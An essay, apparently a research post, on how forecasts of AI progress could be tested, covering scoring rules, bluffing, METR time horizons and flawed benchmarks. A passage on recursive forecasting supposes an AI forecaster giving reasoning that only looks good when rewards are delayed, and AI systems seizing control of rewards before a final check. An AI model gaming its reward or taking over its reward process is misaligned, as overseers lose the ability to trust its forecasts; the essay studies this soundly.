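Some errors come from the wording of a question. One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. They corrected the report after outside readers objected, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that description.

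The two figures can be quite different. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, he expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it does not, he expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. His average prediction for the panel's vote is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. This is his best answer under the squared-error rule LEAP uses for single estimates. If the penalty were the absolute error, his best answer would be 10%. He would not report the 20% chance he gives to rapid progress in either case.

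Some panelists probably answered the wrong question, and at least one superforecaster later admitted that he had. The organizers worded the question indirectly because anyone can count votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. But the indirect wording also made the question harder to understand. Murphy and colleagues excluded a different question, about AI in schools, from their analysis because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways. A tester who sees only the numbers cannot tell a well-informed panelist who misread a question from one who was guessing.

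### Is there evidence of bluffing?

To detect strategic reporting, a researcher would need evidence that forecasts differ from private beliefs, or that they change when the reward changes. Accuracy is not enough, because an honest expert can be wrong about AI and a bluffer can be right by luck or by extending a trend. The reviews of the XPT, LEAP and the 2025 survey mainly compare forecasts with outcomes, so they cannot show whether forecasters reported strategically.

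Forecasters' explanations suggest that at least some errors were honest. Epoch AI looked at why people underestimated progress on Cybench. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny of their systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The second group suspected the companies of reporting strategically, but that does not mean they were bluffing in their own forecasts.

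Some people who make public forecasts stand to gain from what others believe. Murphy and colleagues quote several heads of AI companies who predicted very rapid progress. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Predictions like this may help a company attract investors, but that does not show that Musk disbelieved what he said. He also gave no probability for that date, so a scoring rule cannot measure how wrong he was.

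Commercial interests can favor slower timelines too. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a LEAP survey about when AI would beat superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the summary differed greatly from the full report. The company has a stake in the answer, but its complaint is about how other people's forecasts were interpreted and is not evidence that anyone misreported a belief.

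There is therefore very little direct evidence of strategic motives in forecasts of AI milestones. The clearest admissions come from people forecasting other subjects, such as the Kaggle winner who modelled his rivals' basketball predictions and the CSET-Foretell user who gave less weight to points he would have to wait years to receive.

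## What could a rejection test for AI milestone forecasts exclude?

None of these projects describes a test that a forecaster can fail by forecasting badly, so the test below is only an illustration. It combines the likelihood-ratio test and the payoffs for passing and failing that Pomatto uses.

1. The tester names 20 AI milestones and a date, one year ahead, when she will check them.
2. She admits five laws, each based on a different pace of progress. METR's 50% time horizon stays where it is under the slowest pace, and grows 4-fold, 16-fold, 64-fold or 256-fold under the others. Each pace also implies probabilities for the other milestones.
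3. The forecaster commits to one of the five laws or declines.
4. On the date, he passes if his law gave the results a higher probability than the equal average of the five laws did.
5. Passing earns him *w*, rejection costs him *l*, and declining gives him zero.

The 50% horizon works like the 80% horizon in LEAP's survey, but for tasks that a system completes half the time.

If the results always show clearly which pace was right, the right law gives them about five times the probability that the average does, because it makes up a fifth of the average and the other four laws give the results almost no probability. An informed forecaster therefore passes. As with the five coins earlier, a bluffer can guarantee only a one-in-five chance of passing, by picking a law at random. His expected payoff is then *w*/5 − 4*l*/5, so a worst-case forecaster stays away if *l* is more than *w*/4.

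A bluffer who follows the news will probably think one pace of AI progress is more likely than the others. If he gives it a 60% chance of being right, his expected payoff is 0.6*w* − 0.4*l*, so he stays out only if the fine *l* is more than 1.5 times the reward *w*. The same calculation gives the fine that would keep other forecasters out.

| Forecaster | Chance of passing he counts on | Stays away if *l* exceeds |
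|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, thinks all five paces possible | 20% | 0.25*w* |
| Worst-case, thinks only two paces possible | 50% | *w* |
| 60% sure of one pace | 60% | 1.5*w* |
| 90% sure of one pace | 90% | 9*w* |
| Informed, but measurement errors fail him one time in 20 | 95% | 19*w* |

A fine of 10*w* would therefore keep out everyone in the table except the informed forecaster, but not someone who is wrongly 95% sure of a pace.

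### Many milestones, one pace

Adding milestones may help the tester work out which pace was right, but the bluffer's chance stays at one in five because he still has only the pace to guess.

A bluffer would do much worse if the milestones were independent. Suppose each has either a 90% or a 10% chance, and the forecaster has to say which. The average of all the possible laws then gives each milestone a 50% chance. With ten milestones, a forecaster beats this average if at least eight results go the way he called more likely. An informed forecaster has a 93% chance of doing so, while a bluffer can guarantee himself at most about a 5.5% chance. With 20 milestones, a forecaster needs 15 such results, and the chances become 99% for the informed forecaster and 2% for the bluffer.

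Real AI milestones are probably closer to the case where one pace of progress drives them all. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld were quite correlated with scores on three benchmarks of coding and machine-learning research, and it suggests that all five may reflect the same underlying capability.

Metaculus has proposed giving related questions less weight. If *N* questions ask whether one quantity will pass different levels, each gets a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Four questions about whether the time horizon will pass different lengths are enough to separate five paces, and together they would count as 1.9 independent questions. A group of 64 would count as about six.

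Testing over separate periods would help more. If the second year's pace were independent of the first year's, two years would have 25 possible combinations. A bluffer who had to commit to both paces at the start would pass one time in 25, and a fine of *w*/24 would deter a worst-case bluffer. But an expert would have to know next year's pace as well as this year's.

### How far apart are two published paces?

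METR (2026), in a table from January, estimates that the 50% time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since the series began in 2019, and every 88.6 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows 3.6-fold or 17-fold in a year, which is close to two of the five paces in the illustration.

The best system in the table, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A forecaster who committed to the slower rate would predict 19 hours a year later, and one who committed to the faster rate would predict 93 hours, a difference of a factor of 4.8. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is almost as wide, running from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. Both forecasters could therefore have some grounds to claim success after a single measurement.

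Anyone can look up these two rates, so a bluffer may rule out no growth, 64-fold growth and 256-fold growth as unrealistic and toss a coin between the other two. If he is right to rule those three out, he passes half the time, and the tester needs a fine above *w* to deter him.

The tester could try to make guessing harder by admitting five evenly spaced rates between METR's two. If she could measure every horizon to within a factor of two, she could reliably distinguish neighboring predictions only once they differed by at least a factor of four, which would take about three and a half years. By then, the fastest rate would predict a horizon of about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, and METR could not time people on tasks that long.

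### When the yardstick breaks

The time horizon became hard to measure much sooner than that. On May 8, 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Both forecasters above had predicted more than 16 hours after a year. If the tester could only record "above 16 hours", the result would fit both predictions, and she couldn't tell which was better. Starting from 320 minutes, the faster rate passes 16 hours after 140 days and the slower one after 311 days, so she would have to check between those dates.

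Measurements below the limit can be very imprecise too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to a result between about 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 soon got an estimate of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her whole 15-to-40-hour range.

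The measure used to judge a forecast may also change after the forecaster commits. METR's January table used more tasks and fewer models than its earlier version. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated growth rate therefore rose from tenfold to 17-fold a year, though no system had become more capable. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in its figures for how long tasks take people might lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

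*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful. The longer tasks should make long time horizons easier to measure, but a forecast made in January 2026 was about a different set of tasks.

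A forecaster can also pass on one set of tasks and fail on another. METR (2026) found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of less than four hours, compared with METR's 12 hours for a model released in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data like these to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, a tester can only test claims about the pace of progress on a particular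 measure.

A model's score on a benchmark can depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test. On September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation uses the lower score for comparison with other models, because the harness that produced the higher score used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. Suppose a milestone was a score of at least 80%, and a fast law gave it a 90% chance while a slow law gave it 10%. The 99.9% score would favor the fast law by nine to one, while the 62.7% score would favor the slow law by nine to one.

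Some benchmarks contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes FrontierMath after an update that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

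About 82 of the benchmark's problems were flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 in AI Digest's survey was 88%. The flaws may not fully explain why that forecast was too high, because Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training. But a tester who fined people for forecasting 88% would have fined some of them for trusting the benchmark.

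The same survey had smaller problems with other results. The organizers changed the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its review, and the RE-Bench result covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

A careful tester would name the version of each benchmark, the harness and the organization that runs it. She would also need a rule for benchmarks that become unusable. Dropping their milestones could favor slow forecasts, since fast progress is what makes benchmarks too easy. It would be better to make "no longer measurable" one of the possible results and require each law to include a probability for it. Someone who expected very fast progress could then get credit for predicting that METR would run out of hard tasks.

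### Forecasters who can affect the result

Some of the people who know most about AI progress can also change it, or at least change what the public sees. Suppose a manager at an AI company has committed to a forecast of slow progress, and his company is about to pass a milestone that would refute it. If he can delay the announcement until after the deadline, he earns *w* instead of losing the fine *l*. If *l* is 10*w*, the delay is worth 11*w* to him. A larger fine deters bluffers better, but it also increases the reward for this kind of interference.

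He may not even need to delay anything. METR doesn't measure every model, and in September 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. A company could also raise its measured horizon, possibly without meaning to, by training its models on the topics of METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of those tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025, and that the topics of those 14 were public. A reader replied that the long trend and similar trends in other data were harder to fake.

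The tester could ban employees of AI companies, but she would lose many of the best-informed forecasters. She would also have to watch for forecasters who change jobs. Cotra, for example, now works at METR, which measures the horizon she forecast. Nothing suggests that this affects the measurements, but if Cotra had a large sum at stake, the tester would want someone outside METR to make them.

A forecast can affect the result even if the forecaster does nothing more. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a high estimate of some risk may lead people to reduce it. A forecaster whose warning worked would then look wrong, and could be fined under the test. Asking forecasters what would happen if nobody acted would avoid this problem, but no one could check their answers once people had acted.

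### Milestones that come too late

Forecasts for 2040 could not be tested until 2040, when the forecaster may no longer care. Money may also be worth less to him if AI makes everyone rich. Sempere says that a forecaster asked whether we will get unimaginable wealth does best to answer "no", because the reward for a correct "yes" would hardly matter.

The same problem can make a forecaster in the illustrative test report the opposite of what he believes. Suppose he thinks a fast pace is 60% likely and a slow one 40%, and the fine is 2*w*. If money kept its value, he would expect to lose 0.2*w* by reporting the fast pace and more by reporting the slow one, so he would decline the test. Now suppose money would be worth only a tenth as much to him after fast progress. Reporting the slow pace then has an expected value of 0.4*w* − 0.6 × 0.2*w*, or 0.28*w*, so he takes the test and reports the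 pace he thinks is less likely.

One way to avoid a long wait is to ask for a forecast of a later forecast. Sempere mentions this idea but warns that it adds indirection and work. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adapts it for AI forecasters. Arun considers models that only pursue rewards they get soon after they answer. Such a model might forecast next month's events well but answer questions about next year with reasoning that only looks good, because developers can't wait a year to reward it.

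His example is an election on November 7. On August 7, the developers ask the model to predict its September 7 answer. On September 7, they ask it to predict its October 7 answer, and on October 7, they ask it who will win. They reward each of the first two answers by how close it comes to the next one, and the last by how close it comes to the election result.

The argument for honesty works backwards from the result. In October, the model does best to report its honest probability. Suppose that in September it assigns a 60% chance to news that would raise its October forecast to 80%, and a 40% chance to news that would lower it to 30%. Under a squared-error rule, its best prediction of its October forecast is the average, 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which is also its honest probability in September that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies in August, so each answer should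 be an honest forecast of the election.

The forecasting method depends on its final check. If AI systems might take control of the rewards before then, a forecaster would fit the last answer in the chain, and so the earlier ones too, to whatever those systems were expected to reward. This makes the method a poor way to forecast an AI takeover, and Arun recommends it mainly for questions that will be settled well before one could happen. The final check can also use a bad measure. If developers ask which technique for detecting misaligned AI will work best, but judge the techniques on models they have deliberately made misaligned, the forecaster's best answer is the technique that does best on those models, even though it may fail on real cases.

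The model must also believe that the developers will give it the later rewards. Its forecasts may be self-fulfilling, too. In Arun's story, several AI companies ask a model whether their rivals will stay cautious. The model predicts that most will speed up, and each company speeds up because of the forecast.

Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose a model with an optimistic bias sets each monthly forecast two percentage points above its prediction of the next one. Over 12 steps, the first forecast would be 24 points too high. Arun notes that the bias would grow exponentially under a logarithmic score, but he expects training to reduce it because developers can see the error at each step.

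The proposal would not transfer easily to human experts, who can think more than one step ahead. Suppose an expert's honest probability jumps from 50% to 90%, and he has four more forecasts to make before the result. Under squared error, moving to 90% at once adds 0.16 to his total error, while moving ten points at a time adds only 0.04, so an expert who cares about his total score will report good news slowly.

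The total score does not show who has learned anything either. A forecaster who says 50% every month has no error until the end, when he gets 0.25. One who starts at 50%, learns a lot and always reports honestly has many small errors along the way, which also add up to 0.25 on average. The tester has to look at the late forecasts separately to see the difference.

### Who would count as informed?

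The illustrative test assumes that an informed forecaster knows which pace is right, but nobody knows this about AI. The people with the best information probably work at AI companies, which have stronger models than the public can use, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A November 2026 study left much uncertainty about how much AI progress had sped up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks gave 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

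Suppose the same range applied to the doublings of the time horizon, and the old pace was two doublings, or fourfold growth, a year. Then 1.3 times that pace would mean sixfold growth a year, and three times that pace would mean 64-fold growth. So after 11 weeks inside the company, an honest researcher could rule out only two of the five paces in the illustration, no growth and 256-fold growth.

The researcher would have to report a mixture of the other three paces, but the test admits only single paces. The tester could admit mixtures and pass anyone whose law gave the results at least 1.6 times the probability that the average gave them. An equal mixture of three paces reaches 1.67 if one of them is right, so the researcher would pass. But a bluffer could pick three paces at random and pass 60% of the time. Deterring a worst-case bluffer would then require a fine above 1.5*w*, six times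 as much as before. A bluffer who was 60% sure of one pace and thought the others equally likely could add two of them to his report and expect to pass 80% of the time, so the fine would have to exceed 4*w* to deter him.

A bluffer could also copy METR's published range. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion. A researcher who saw the evidence and a reader who saw only the headline could submit the same forecast, and no test of that forecast could distinguish between them.

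People who work at an AI company can still be poorly informed about its pace. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain differs from the company's. Outside experts erred in the other direction. Zvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

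The speed-up also makes it harder to choose the admissible set. A tester who allowed only constant paces in October 2025 would have rejected anyone who correctly predicted that progress would accelerate. If she admits laws with changing paces, she needs more measurements to tell them apart. If she also admits every average of those laws, bluffers can again report the average.

### Scoring short-term questions instead

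With a proper score, the tester doesn't have to turn away forecasters who are honestly uncertain. Suppose she asks for probabilities for the five paces, divides the probability the forecaster gave the right pace by 20%, and pays the natural logarithm of the result. Someone who knows nothing can report 20% for each pace and get zero. A forecaster who correctly narrows the five down to three equally likely paces gets 0.51, and one who knows the pace gets 1.61. A forecaster who is 60% sure of one pace and gives 10% to each of the others expects 0.38, so he takes part and reports what he believes. The fine in the rejection test could have kept him out, and the tester would then not have learned his probabilities.

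One year's score is weak evidence of whether an expert's probabilities deserve trust, so a tester would want many questions that resolve quickly, possibly hundreds. Suppose the true probability is 70% on every question, and the expert says 70% while the public forecast is 60%. The expert's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions. The tester would need about 340 independent questions for the expert's expected lead to be twice its standard error. If AI progress supplied ten independent questions a quarter, this would take more than eight years.

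Forecasting tournaments have the same problem. When Metaculus gave less weight to related questions in its 2024 contest for AI forecasters, one entrant that had answered over 100 questions fell from 18th place to 36th. Metaculus concluded that tournaments contain far more statistical noise than most people expect.

Short-term questions may also reward the wrong habits. Sempere gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance each year. In most years, a forecaster who says 0% gets a slightly better score than one who says 2%, and this can continue for decades. Someone who always predicts little change could build an excellent record on quarterly AI questions and then miss a sudden acceleration. The rejection test would reject his forecast after one year if he had committed to a forecast of slow progress and progress was clearly fast.

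A tester could combine the two methods by scoring everyone on new questions each quarter and offering the test with a fine only to people who claim to know the pace for the coming year. A forecaster who made that claim but refused the test would still have a score, but the tester would have a reason to discount his certainty. That reason would be weaker if he refused because he was afraid of losing money or doubted that the benchmark would last the year.
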